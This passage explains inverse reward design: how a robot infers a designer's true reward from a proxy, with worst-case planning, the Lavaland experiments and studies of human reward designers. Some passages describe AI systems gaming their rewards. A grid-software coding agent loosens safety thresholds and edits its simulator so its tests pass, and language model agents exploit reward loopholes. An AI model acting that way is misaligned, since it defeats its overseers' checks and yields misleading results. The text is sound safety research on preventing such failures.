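P(r | r̃) ∝ exp(β · V(r̃, r)) · P(r) / Z(r)

Suppose the park has a dirt path to the target and a shortcut across the grass, which adds 1 to the reward because it is shorter. If Alice wants the grass protected, crossing it subtracts 3, so the shortcut is worth −2 compared with the dirt path. If she doesn't care about grass, it is worth 1. She can write a grass penalty of 0, 2, 4 or 6 and a lava penalty of 0 or 10, which gives eight possible proxies. Let β be 1, and assume the robot perfectly optimizes whichever proxy she writes.

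| Grass penalty in the proxy | Number of proxies | Behaviour in the park | True reward if grass matters | True reward if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | Takes the shortcut | −2 | 1 |
| 2, 4 or 6 | 6 | Takes the dirt path | 0 | 0 |

Alice writes a grass penalty of 2 and no lava penalty. If grass matters to her, she writes this proxy with probability 1 / (6 + 2 · exp(−2)) = 0.159. If it doesn't, the probability is 1 / (6 + 2 · exp(1)) = 0.087. Starting from even odds, the robot's probability that grass matters rises to 0.65. A penalty of 4 or 6 would have given the same posterior, because the robot learns only from the behaviour that the proxy produces.

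The proxy doesn't change the robot's prior beliefs about lava, because whatever the true reward is, Alice was exactly as likely to write the same grass penalty with a lava penalty of 10 as to write this proxy.

The missing lava penalty is no evidence about lava when the training park has only a shortcut across grass. If the shortcut had crossed lava instead, the omission would be nearly conclusive evidence that lava is harmless. Suppose crossing lava lowers Alice's reward by either 10 or 0. A proxy without a lava penalty would then have sent the robot across during training, for a true reward of −9 if lava is harmful. A designer who wanted to avoid lava would almost never write such a proxy, so the probability that lava is harmful would fall from 0.5 to 0.0002.

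*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) instead assumes that, given the true reward, the proxy is independent of the environment. This is reasonable for an environment the designer has never seen, and it holds for Alice and the lava field. But a robot that used only this assumption could not tell that Alice had a reason to think about grass but no reason to think about lava.

### The sum over everything she could have written

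As in the basic choice rule, the term Z(r) cancels any constant that a candidate true reward adds to everything the robot might do.

Z(r) also makes the posterior depend on which proxies the robot thinks Alice considered. Six of the eight proxies in the example produce the dirt path. If the option set contained one proxy for each behaviour, the posterior probability that grass matters would be 0.77 instead of 0.65. The problem of near-copies arises again here because many differently written reward functions lead to the same driving.

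The likelihood is also hard to compute. Even five features with ten possible weights each allow 100,000 proxies, and the robot has to solve a planning problem for each proxy to find out how it would have behaved under it. Statisticians call such a likelihood doubly intractable, because the sum over proxies has too many terms and each term is hard to calculate.

*Inverse Reward Design* offers two approximations. One is to draw a limited number of proxies at random, solve the planning problem for each, and add up only those terms. The robot needs to do this planning only once. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) store the resulting trajectories and rescore them under every candidate true reward.

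A random sample can miss important alternatives. Suppose the robot draws three of Alice's eight proxies and all three produce the dirt path, which happens more than a third of the time. Z(r) is then 3 whether or not grass matters, so the robot learns nothing. The 2017 paper reports that it helped to add the candidate reward itself to the sample, as if Alice could have written it. Here, a robot considering the hypothesis that grass doesn't matter would add the shortcut, and the posterior would move to 0.59, closer to the correct 0.65.

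The other approximation replaces the proxy with demonstrations. The robot works out how it would behave in the training environment if it pursued the proxy. It then pretends that Alice demonstrated this behaviour β times, and applies inverse reinforcement learning. A robot that trusts its designer more imagines more demonstrations. In the formula, the sum over proxies becomes a sum over trajectories:

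P(r | r̃) ∝ (exp(V(r̃, r)) / Σ exp(r(ξ)))^β · P(r)

Here ξ runs over every possible trajectory in the training environment. Well-known algorithms can handle this sum, and the robot has to plan only for the proxy Alice wrote.

The two sums can give different answers. If the only trajectories are the dirt path and the shortcut, the demonstration method gives a posterior of 0.77 at β = 1 and 0.997 at β = 5, while the full sum over eight proxies gives 0.65 and 0.98. The demonstration method also assumes that Alice could have obtained any trajectory. If her reward functions can only add up a few simple features, she may be unable to obtain some good trajectories. The robot would then infer that she didn't want them, much as the robot in the coffee-cup example inferred that a novice wanted to spill coffee.

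### Planning when the proxy is silent

The robot still has to choose an action using its posterior over rewards. Suppose it reaches a lava field where taking a shortcut across the lava gains 1 unit of reward, minus a lava penalty that is either 10 or 0 under Alice's true reward. The robot knows that the training environment had no lava, so its belief about the penalty is still its prior. If p is the prior probability that the penalty is 10, the shortcut's expected reward relative to the long way round is 1 − 10p.

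| Prior probability that lava costs 10 | Average value of the shortcut | Planner that maximises the average | Value in the worst case | Worst-case planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −4 | Goes round | −9 | Goes round |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | Crosses | −9 | Goes round |

A robot can do the inference perfectly and still drive into the lava if it then maximises the average reward across the candidate reward functions. This is the same as maximising their mean, which is a single reward function, so planning with it discards the information about where the proxy is unreliable.

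Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the paper's first author, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a robot that maximises the average won't behave very differently in practice from one that pursues the proxy literally. The inference doesn't make unfamiliar ground more likely to be harmful than helpful, so the red surface could be a magic carpet that takes the robot straight to the target. If lava were equally likely to bring a reward of −10 or +10, the shortcut would be worth 1 on average, and the robot would cross.

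The researchers therefore had the robot draw a set of candidate rewards from the posterior and choose the trajectory whose worst reward across those candidates is highest. Hadfield-Menell defended this as a way to use the knowledge that some mistakes are catastrophic without specifying how likely they are. A prior could in principle contain that knowledge, but Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, pointed out that it would have to be lopsided, since a prior that allowed for extreme rewards in both directions would leave the average unchanged.

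The robot's caution therefore comes from the planner or the prior, not from the proxy reward. Inverse reward design identifies situations where the proxy gives no information about the true reward. Someone still has to decide that the robot should expect bad outcomes there, which seems right for household robots and cars.

Later work by some of the same researchers often didn't use worst-case planning. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* plans with the posterior mean for simplicity, and acknowledges that this ignores uncertainty. Mindermann and colleagues also plan with the mean when they test their method. Planning with the mean makes more sense when the designer has given enough information to settle most of the important questions.

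### Why the worst case needs a reference point

Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that his first attempt at worst-case planning "totally failed" and that he took a long time to find out why. The cause was that the zero point of each candidate reward function was unknown, so its values could all be shifted by a constant. These constants don't affect a planner that maximises the average reward, but a worst-case planner compares rewards across candidates, so the constants can determine what it does.

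Suppose one candidate reward treats lava as harmless and another treats it as harmful. We can write the second reward by either subtracting 10 for touching lava or adding 10 for staying off it. Both versions express the same preferences between the two routes.

| Candidate reward | Long way round | Shortcut across the lava |
|---|---|---|
| Lava is harmless | 0 | 1 |
| Touching lava costs 10 | 0 | −9 |
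| Keeping off lava earns 10 | 10 | 1 |

If the robot considers the top two rows, the worst case is 0 for the long way and −9 for the shortcut, so it takes the long way. If the harmful candidate is instead written as in the bottom row, the worst case is still 0 for the long way but 1 for the shortcut, so the robot drives into the lava. This happens because the worst case for the long way now comes from the candidate that gives no bonus.

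The remedy is to choose a reference that must have the same value under every candidate and to measure everything else against it. If the long way round is worth 0 under every candidate, the bottom row becomes the same as the middle one. The reference also determines what the robot does when it is very uncertain, because the reference is the only option that can't score badly under any candidate. As Hadfield-Menell put it, "you have to say what to do in that case."

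*Inverse Reward Design* compares three reference points:

- **The starting state.** A very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. This is a sensible default in a living room, but a poor one on a motorway.
- **The behaviour that the proxy produced in training.** The robot tries to encounter the same mix of terrain as it would have in the park.
- **All the trajectories available.** For each candidate reward, the robot subtracts a measure of how much reward the environment offers overall, so it looks for a trajectory that compares well with the alternatives under every candidate.

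The training behaviour worked best in the researchers' trials. They think this is because the test maps were similar enough to the training maps to contain a familiar kind of route, and they expect the best choice to vary with the situation.

The robot must also decide whether to look for the worst candidate reward once per trajectory or once per step. Suppose one candidate gives −10 for lava and 0 for ice, and another gives the reverse. A route across one square of each has a worst case of −10 if the robot scores the whole route with a single candidate. If it can use a different candidate at each step, the worst case is −20, although no candidate gives the route that value. If a detour around both squares has a reward of −15 under either candidate, the robot would take it only when it looks for the worst candidate at each step.

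The second rule is therefore more pessimistic than the robot's own beliefs, but it was substantially more robust in the trials. The researchers suggest that this has to do with sampling. Suppose there are three unfamiliar terrains, and each sampled candidate has an independent, even chance of penalising each one. With ten samples, there is a 74% chance that at least one candidate penalises all three. The second rule requires only that each terrain be penalised by at least one of the ten candidates, and the chance of that is over 99%.

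### The Lavaland experiments

The researchers tested their approach in a simulated grid called Lavaland, where the robot should reach a target quickly, keep off the grass and avoid lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They recorded the share of runs in which the robot touched lava, and compared robots that used inverse reward design with one that pursued the proxy literally.

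In the simplest version, the robot had an indicator for each type of terrain, including lava. This version models a negative side effect, which is harm that occurs because the designer left something out of the reward. Every weight on the lava indicator leads to the same behaviour in training, so the posterior contains candidate rewards that penalise lava heavily, and the worst-case planner avoids lava.

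Another version models reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its reward in a way the designer didn't intend. The robot had two sensors, which always agreed about the terrain during training. On the test maps, lava looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other. Suppose a target is worth 1 and grass −0.2. Alice's true reward could depend on either sensor, because both fit the training environment equally well. A lava square is then worth 1 under one candidate reward and −0.2 under the other, while a real target is worth 1 under both, so the worst-case planner heads for the real target.

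In practice, a designer who forgets about lava won't have built an indicator for it. In the two harder versions, the robot instead received 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The intended rewards were 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The researchers fitted one kind of proxy, a linear formula over the 50 raw numbers, to 1,000 examples of the familiar terrains. The other kind classified each square as dirt, grass or target and then assigned the corresponding reward.

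Lava can be identified as unfamiliar from the raw numbers, even though nothing labels it. If each terrain always gave the same 50 readings, the three familiar terrains would fix at most three combinations of the 50 weights. Many different weightings would then give the same rewards for dirt, grass and the target but different rewards for lava. The worst-case planner would avoid lava because its reward varies across these weightings.

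In the paper's experiments, robots that used inverse reward design touched lava less often than the literal robot. The results with raw numbers broadly matched those of the simpler versions, but every method did much worse with the classifier. The classifier had only three terrain labels, so it had to give lava one of them, and if it labelled even one lava square a target, the literal robot had a reason to go there. Inverse reward design also did worse because the robot simulated its training behaviour on terrain the classifier had already labelled, while its candidate rewards were linear formulas over the raw numbers, which couldn't easily reproduce the classifier's sharp distinctions.

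These experiments show that the method can work when its assumptions hold. They are weaker evidence that it would help a real designer, because no person wrote any of the proxies. In the simpler versions, the researchers drew the proxy at random, and in the harder ones they fixed the intended rewards themselves. They also chose their planning method after a preliminary comparison on the side-effect and reward-hacking versions, which probably inflates the results for those two.

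The share of runs in which the robot touches lava also doesn't measure how much useful work the robot gives up by being cautious. A robot that never left its starting square would touch no lava and get a perfect score.

The method also depends on which rewards the robot considers. All the candidates were weighted sums of features, and the researchers warn that the prior must include something close to the true reward. If the robot saw each terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, there might be no weighted sum of the three that expresses what Alice wants. The robot would then be planning for the worst case among rewards that are all wrong.

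### The price of caution

A worst-case planner avoids unfamiliar things whether they are bad or good. The researchers give the example of a giant pot of gold, which the robot would avoid just as it would avoid lava.

Suppose an unfamiliar yellow object lies one step out of the robot's way, and taking that step reduces the reward by 1. The robot assigns a 99% chance to the object being worth 100 to Alice and a 1% chance to it being worth nothing. The detour would gain 98 on average but lose 1 in the worst case, so the robot walks past. It would do the same if the chance of a worthless object were one in a million, as long as its sample of candidate rewards included that possibility.

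Because of this condition, planning for the worst case does not always keep the robot off the lava. If each candidate reward has a prior probability of 0.05 of penalising lava and the robot draws 20 candidates, there is a 36% chance that none of them does, and the robot drives across. With 100 candidates, the chance falls to 0.6%. If rewards follow a bell curve, they have no lower limit, so the robot can only plan for the lowest value it has drawn. On average, this is 1.5 standard deviations below the mean with 10 draws and 3.2 with 1,000. The robot's caution therefore depends on the number of draws, which an engineer may have chosen to save computing time.

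One compromise is to maximise the average over the worst tenth of cases. When the probability of costly lava is 0.05, half of the worst tenth are losses of 9 and half are gains of 1, so the average is −4 and the robot goes round. When the probability is 0.001, the average is 0.9 and the robot crosses. It also collects the yellow object, whose value averages 89 in the worst tenth. The 2017 paper cites research on rules of this kind but doesn't test one. Someone would have to choose the fraction, but that is easier to discuss with Alice than the number of samples.

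Another approach to side effects penalises a robot for changes it can't undo, regardless of what the designer intended. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that such a method would avoid lava if driving into it had consequences of that kind, such as destroying the robot, but not merely because the designer had left lava out of the objective. Inverse reward design would avoid lava for that reason. It can also protect something the robot could easily put back, if the training environment gave no evidence about its value.

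*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also plans against many rewards at once, training a system against a set of plausible proxies that correlate closely enough with the true reward. The user has to choose how close a correlation to assume, whereas inverse reward design gets its set of candidate rewards from the training environment.

### Asking the designer

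The 2017 paper suggests that the posterior will be most useful for deciding what to ask the designer. In the lava example with a prior of 0.05, a robot that maximises the average reward expects 0.5 from crossing. If it could ask Alice first, it would cross in 95% of cases and go round in the rest, for an average of 0.95. Asking therefore adds 0.45 to the average reward, and is worthwhile if the burden on her is less than that. At a prior of 0.5, this limit is 0.5.

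Mindermann and colleagues developed a way to choose such questions. In their example, Alice designs a reward function for a program that buys plane tickets. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the function until the program picks the best flight available, a $7 nonstop one. She has forgotten to penalise overnight flights, and nothing in the training environment reminded her. A robot using inverse reward design can infer only that she considers the $7 flight the best, not how she would rank the others.

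The program therefore asks her to choose between two reward functions. One would make it buy a $6 overnight flight, and the other an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the flight she wants most, but her choice of the second shows that she would pay $2 more to avoid flying overnight. With five possible reward functions and a designer who makes no mistakes, a single free choice can have only five outcomes. Repeated choices between pairs of them can reveal the designer's whole ranking, which has 120 possible orders.

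Small questions also remove most of the computational problem, because the option set is explicit and Z(r) has only two terms. A written reward is then nearly as easy to interpret as a comparison between two clips.

Mindermann and colleagues tested this in simulations with flights described by 20 features and with a grid containing 20 hot and cold objects. A single choice from a large set of reward functions taught the system more than one from a small set. But after as few as five questions, small sets led to better behaviour in new environments than the original method, even though the researchers ran that method repeatedly. Choosing the most informative questions helped further. The simulated designer answered using the same formula the system used to interpret the answers, so the tests don't show how well people can judge between two reward functions that both lead to poor results.

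These questions are limited because the system interprets each answer through the behaviour that the reward functions produce in the training environment. The flight example works because that environment already contained overnight flights. In a park without lava, two reward functions that differ only in their lava penalty would produce the same behaviour, so the system would learn nothing from Alice's choice between them.

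Hadfield-Menell advises a designer who notices such a gap to add the missing element to the development environment, so that her reward function does carry information about lava. Another option is to correct the written function directly. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) presents a method for this that assumes the proxy is optimistic, which roughly means that it doesn't undervalue good behaviour. The method still outperformed other ways of repairing the proxy in a grid world where the researchers deliberately broke this assumption.

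Alice can only add lava to the park if she thinks of it, and her original problem was that she didn't. The robot is better placed to notice the omission because it has the posterior and can see the lava. When its candidate rewards agree about every route except the one across the red squares, it can stop and show her that route.

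## How reward designers work, and what that does to the inference

Inverse reward design treats the reward function Alice writes as a choice. The robot knows exactly what she typed, but to interpret it, the robot has to guess which other reward functions she considered, which environment she had in mind, how she expected the robot to behave, and why she included each term. Lavaland was tidier than real design work, because the researchers supplied the proxy and told the robot which environment it came from.

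### An oversight that looks like approval

Alice tested her robot in a park without lava. Suppose the robot's records wrongly show a shortcut across lava in that park, perhaps because somebody updated the map after she finished. The robot assumes that Alice chose the proxy she wrote, which would have sent it across the lava, over one that would have sent it around.

Alice never thought about lava, so the probability that it is harmful should have stayed at 0.5. Instead, the robot treats her omission as approval, and with the numbers from the earlier lava calculation, the probability falls to 0.0002.

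Planning for the worst case gives little protection, because the planner draws its candidate rewards from this posterior. Even 100 draws have only a 2% chance of including one that penalises lava. A little doubt about the records helps much more. If the robot assigns a 10% chance to the park having had no lava, the probability that lava is harmful falls only to 0.07, and 100 draws will almost certainly include a candidate that penalises it.

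If the records leave out lava that was really there, the robot keeps its prior, so it loses evidence but doesn't gain false evidence. A robot that is unsure what its designer tested is therefore safer assuming that she tested less. For example, a simulator may generate a thousand maps while the designer watches the robot on only ten. If the robot counts all thousand as tested, it will infer that she approved of its behavior on many maps she never saw.

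### The robot that the designer expected

To work out how good a proxy was, the robot also needs to know how Alice expected it to behave. The calculations so far assumed that she expected a perfect optimiser. *Inverse Reward Design* assumes that she expects an approximately optimal robot, which follows a Boltzmann rule of its own and sometimes takes the worse route, and this can change the conclusion.

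In the earlier park example, the shortcut across the grass gains 1 before any penalty, and Alice can write a penalty of 0, 2, 4 or 6. A perfect optimiser crosses the grass only if the penalty is 0. An approximately optimal robot might cross with probability 1 / (1 + exp(penalty − 1)). The table shows what the robot infers in each case if it starts from even odds.

| Grass penalty Alice wrote | Perfect optimiser: chance of crossing | Probability that grass matters | Approximate optimiser: chance of crossing | Probability that grass matters |
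|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.08 | 73% | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0% | 0.65 | 27% | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0% | 0.65 | 5% | 0.64 |
| 6 | 0% | 0.65 | 1% | 0.66 |

If Alice expected the robot to be a perfect optimiser, a penalty of 2 is evidence that grass matters. If she expected it to be a sloppy one, the same penalty is weak evidence that grass doesn't matter, because someone who cared would have written a larger penalty to keep the robot off the grass.

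The designer also has expectations about what the system can do. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* describes a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software and is rewarded for keeping outages low and for writing code that passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so a capable agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and edits the simulator so the code still passes. If the designer had tested only agents that couldn't edit the simulator, her reward is no evidence about whether she would object to these changes. But an agent that assumes she expected its present abilities would infer that she had accepted the result.

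Language models make the designer's expectations harder to guess, because two models can respond to the same reward very differently. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted small grid problems into text and gave them to models from 2025. They recorded the reward each model received and a hidden reward that measured the intended task. In one problem, a boat earns reward for crossing arrows on a track and is supposed to complete laps. GPT-5-mini got stuck moving back and forth over one arrow and scored 13 on the hidden reward, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking went round the track and scored 48. A designer who had tested the reward only on Qwen3-235B-Thinking would have seen no reason to change it.

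In a problem about accepting interruption, the second model again got a high hidden reward, but only because it misidentified the interruption tile as something to collect. A designer watching this might wrongly conclude that her reward had taught the model to accept interruption. Good behaviour in training supports the inference only when the reward produced that behaviour.

### Thirty experts and a thirsty agent

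Inverse reward design assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in training. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, tested how well people do this. They recruited 30 people from four American universities who had experience with reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, and watched each work for an hour.

The task uses a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. An agent has 200 steps and should spend as many of them as possible fed. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. A simple correct reward function gives 1 whenever the agent is fed and 0 otherwise. Participants chose the numbers, the learning algorithm and its settings.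 Those who designed the ten best agents received a bonus.

Of the 30 final reward functions, 25 led to the right behaviour when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. So 53% of the experts submitted a reward that failed to describe the task in general, even though the food and water moved to random corners each time an expert trained a new agent.

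Booth and colleagues trace many of these failures to participants scoring each state by how good it seemed, which happened in 83% of the sessions. One participant gave −1 for hungry and thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, and 1 for fed and not thirsty. The ranking is reasonable, since an agent has to drink before it can eat, but the agent maximises the sum of its rewards. It can earn 0.3 for nearly every step it spends beside the water, while a trip to the food risks −1 for every thirsty step on the way back. Its best policy is therefore to stay at the water and keep drinking. Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate.

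The people who praised virtual dogs for each good step made a similar mistake. The participant's ranking also confuses the reward of a state with the reward likely to follow from it, as people do when they judge a clip by where it leads.

This habit is a problem for inverse reward design because the method interprets a proxy only through the behaviour it produces. Suppose a sound reward function would keep the agent fed for 100 steps, and the participant's function keeps it fed for none. If the participant wants a fed agent and β is 1, the Boltzmann rule gives this choice a probability of at most exp(−100). The system will conclude that the participant doesn't care about hunger. Someone who read only the four numbers would come closer to the truth, because the highest one belongs to a state in which the agent is fed.

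A system could use a different grounding for such designers and treat each number as a report of how good a state is, but it would then misread the designers who do think about sums. As with other systematic errors, lowering β would only weaken the wrong conclusion.

Booth and colleagues see their results as support for inverse reward design, because the rewards were often valid in some arrangements and not in others. The results show that taking a written reward literally is unsafe, even when an expert wrote it for a simple task. They give less support to the assumption that the reward produces nearly optimal behaviour in training, which held for most participants in the easy arrangement but failed for most in the hard one.

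### Rewards that fit one algorithm

Before the study with experts, Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 reward functions for the same task by computer. They ranked the functions by how long agents stayed fed during training, then changed either the learning rate or the discount factor, which sets the weight given to later rewards, and ranked them again. The new rankings barely correlated with the old ones, with rank correlations between 0.04 and 0.12 (identical rankings would give 1). With one reward function, agents stayed fed for about 94,000 of 400,000 training steps at a discount factor of 0.8, but only about 13,000 at 0.99.

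They also used four learning algorithms to compare 107 reward functions that participants had written. The correlations between algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. Some of the variation with the discount factor is expected, since an agent that gives less weight to later rewards has a different best policy, but that can't explain the differences between algorithms.

Booth and colleagues call a reward overfitted when it suits one learning setup at the expense of others. They found overfitting in the final choices of 15 of the 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in the easy arrangement. However, their threshold was low, because a choice counted as overfitted if any other reward the participant had tried did better with at least one of three algorithms, by a margin of 2% of the training steps.

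The computer experiments are the stronger evidence. They matter because a robot interpreting a proxy reward has to work out what behaviour that reward would have produced in training. If the robot uses a perfect planner, it may find behaviour the designer never saw, because her algorithm never learned it. The robot would do better to use her algorithm and settings, or a recording of the training runs she watched.

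A record of Alice's work would also help the robot work out the option set. Participants tried 4.1 different reward functions on average, far fewer than they could have written. With a record, the robot could treat each revision as a comparison between two behaviours that Alice had seen. But only about half the participants ever pointed to a specific error before changing a reward. Others were experimenting, so a revision doesn't always express a preference.

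### Bonuses that speed up learning

Designers often add reward terms that don't describe what they want. If an agent gets no reward until it reaches a distant target, it may take a long time to get there by chance, so the designer adds bonuses along the way. This is called reward shaping. In the study, 97% of the experts used it, although every available algorithm could learn the task without it.

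Shaping can be harmless. Suppose Alice gives each position a value Φ that rises as the robot gets closer to the target, and at each step she adds

bonus = Φ(next position) − Φ(current position)

Adding up the bonuses along a route cancels the intermediate positions and leaves Φ(end) − Φ(start). Every route from the start to the target therefore gets the same total bonus, so the bonuses don't change which route is best. If later rewards are discounted, the Φ of the next position in each bonus needs the same discount. Booth and colleagues cite a 1999 result by Ng, Harada and Russell that shaping can leave the best policy unchanged, but they warn that improvised bonuses usually change it.

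Bonuses of the harmless kind don't affect the inference in inverse reward design, because they don't change the robot's behaviour in training. If Alice's robot keeps to the dirt path with or without the bonus, the inferred probability that grass matters is 0.77 either way (with one proxy for each behaviour). This is an advantage over pursuing the proxy literally, because a bonus that makes no difference in the park may have bad effects somewhere else.

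But suppose Alice puts a bonus of 2 at a checkpoint on the grass, halfway to the target. Her grass penalty is also 2, so the shortcut now earns 1 − 2 + 2 = 1 and beats the dirt path. A robot that takes this reward as an expression of her wishes lowers the probability that grass matters to 0.14.

Alice would normally notice a robot driving across the lawn, but she might miss the problem if her learning algorithm settled on the dirt path before it found the shortcut. She would then see good behaviour and keep the bonus. A robot that calculates the best policy for her proxy would infer that she doesn't mind the grass.

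### Designers without training

People with no background in AI may do better than the experts' results suggest. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) asked 15 people recruited online to watch videos of a robot carrying a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. For each video, participants tried to specify the behaviour both as a goal, by choosing a list of facts that should be true at the end, and as a reward function, by assigning points to combinations of facts and actions.

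The rewards were correct in 47% of cases and the goals in 18%, although most participants found goals easier. The usual mistake with goals was to include a fact that was no longer true at the end, such as the robot holding the suitcase. In a follow-up with five people, the videos marked which facts had stopped being true, and 73% of goals and 67% of rewards were correct. In another variation, with 15 people and points for facts alone, both figures were 67%.

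Another 15 people did the reverse task. They saw a goal or a reward function and picked the matching behaviour from three videos. They were right 91% of the time with rewards and 93% with goals.

Rani and colleagues describe these findings as preliminary, and the tasks left out chance events and loops that agents could get stuck in, which had caused the experts the most trouble. A person who scores single states can do well in such a setting, because the agent can't collect the same points repeatedly. The participants also copied a behaviour they had just seen, so they didn't have to decide what they wanted.

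The gap between 47% and 91% fits the idea that people recognise the consequences of a reward function more reliably than they write one with the right consequences. The two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because choosing among three videos is easier than filling in a table of points, and guessing among the videos would give 33%.

### The same mistake in every design

If one reward function is unreliable, Alice could write one for each of several environments and let the robot combine them. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* does this by multiplying the likelihoods of the reward functions, which treats her errors as independent. The habits that Booth and colleagues found make that independence doubtful, because someone who scores single states in one environment will probably do the same in the next.

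Suppose Alice doesn't mind grass but thinks robots should travel on dirt, so she always gives dirt extra points. Her robot keeps to the dirt path in five parks. With one proxy for each behaviour, each park multiplies the odds that grass matters by 3.3, and the five together give odds of 377 to 1.

If the robot allows a 10% chance that one habit explains all five results, the odds are only about 6 to 1 that the designer cares about grass. More agreement lowers the odds, to below 2 to 1 after 20 parks. Someone with a β of 1 who cared about grass would probably have made at least one mistake by then, so perfect consistency makes a habit more likely.

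*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* makes a different assumption, that the proxy is independent of the environment where the agent will act. The proxy can still depend heavily on where Alice tested it. The assumption fails if she knows where the robot is going. For example, if she has heard that the site contains lava and adds a penalty for it, the penalty is evidence that the robot will meet lava.

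The paper uses this assumption to estimate how much a designer would have to specify. She can't fit the proxy to the agent's actual circumstances, so the proxy has to pick out safe outcomes from whatever turns out to be possible. Suppose that, averaged over possible environments, even a very capable agent has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being able to bring about any particular outcome. A safe proxy would then need roughly a million times as much information as it takes to identify one safe outcome.

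The proof assumes that knowing the reward of one outcome reveals nothing about the reward of another, or nothing outside a group of similar outcomes. Many written rewards generalise better. For example, a single grass penalty covers every lawn. The paper argues that generalising would not help enough, but this assumes that similar outcomes are attainable in the same environments, so a group is no easier to reach than any one of its members. The result also applies only to objectives that nobody revises, and the paper recommends continued feedback as one way to avoid the problem.

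### Giving the designer an easier job

When a designer writes one reward function for many environments, a change that fixes the robot's behaviour in one environment often spoils it in another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* has the designer write a separate reward for each environment, which relaxes the assumption that they can find one function that works everywhere.

The researchers tested this with 30 people who designed rewards for a grid world and 60 who designed them for a robot arm moving near a person, a table and a vase. Participants adjusted sliders until the robot followed a route shown on the screen. Across the two studies, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time than writing a joint one, and the resulting behaviour had 69.8% less regret in new environments. Participants also found writing separate rewards easier. Separate rewards still led to lower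 regret when the researchers also applied inverse reward design to the joint reward, so the gain didn't come only from the inference.

In further experiments with five types of terrain, the method helped most when each environment contained three or four of them. When each contained two or all five, the methods performed about equally well. Participants worked faster in environments where many slider settings produced the right route, but regret was lower when few settings did. Environments that make the designer's job easy therefore tend to be less informative.

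These are some of the few tests of inverse reward design with real people, and the improvements are large. But the researchers had already decided what the robot should do, so the participants only had to find numbers that produced that behavior. The method still assumes that the designer's errors are independent.

Mindermann and colleagues ask the designer questions that show her the rewards to choose from, which relaxes the assumption that the system knows which rewards she considered. She can answer by looking at the behaviour each reward produces, the kind of judgment that participants in *Goals vs. Rewards* made well.

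Even a small set of reward functions can be hard to judge if they lead to very different kinds of bad behaviour. Mindermann and colleagues therefore also tested questions in which the designer sets the weights of a few features while the others stay fixed. In simulations, the system learned effectively even when the designer adjusted only one weight at a time. It could even learn a true reward in which features interact, such as an overnight flight being worse when it also has a layover, from questions that used only simple weighted sums. But when it wrongly assumed that the true reward was a simple sum, it became confident and performed badly.

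The researchers consider it an advantage that the designer can set a weight without looking at any behaviour. The study of experts suggests that people make mistakes when they do this, because they score the feature in isolation. The simulated designer could not have made this mistake, because it chose according to the behaviour that each reward produced. An interface for setting weights should probably show the robot's behaviour every time the designer moves a slider.

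Both methods still assume that the designer's choices lead to fairly good behaviour in training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* drops this assumption. Its method starts from the designer's proxy and adds a correction:

repaired reward = proxy reward + learned correction

The system trains a robot on the current reward and has the person compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy, which can be mediocre as long as it is safe. It then uses the answers to fit a correction to the original proxy reward, retrains the robot and repeats the comparison. The method keeps the correction close to zero where the proxy agrees with the person. When they disagree, it tends to lower the reward of the worse trajectory rather than raise the reward of the better one.

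Suppose Alice's proxy reward is 1 for a shortcut across lava and 0 for the long way round, and she says she prefers the long way. The system could explain her answer by penalising lava or by adding a bonus for that detour. Only the penalty will keep the robot off lava elsewhere.

On benchmark tasks known for reward hacking, the method matched or outperformed every alternative the researchers tried, and needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. The researchers generated the answers to the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula, so the experiments don't show how well the method works when people misjudge what they see. But they asked for comparisons of whole trajectories, which avoids some of the uncertainty about how people judge short clips.

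This kind of repair requires seeing the bad behaviour first, so the robot has to drive across the lava, at least in a simulation, before Alice can object. A robot that uses inverse reward design and plans for the worst case can instead ask her before it crosses, provided it knows that the park had no lava. Her answer could then correct the proxy.
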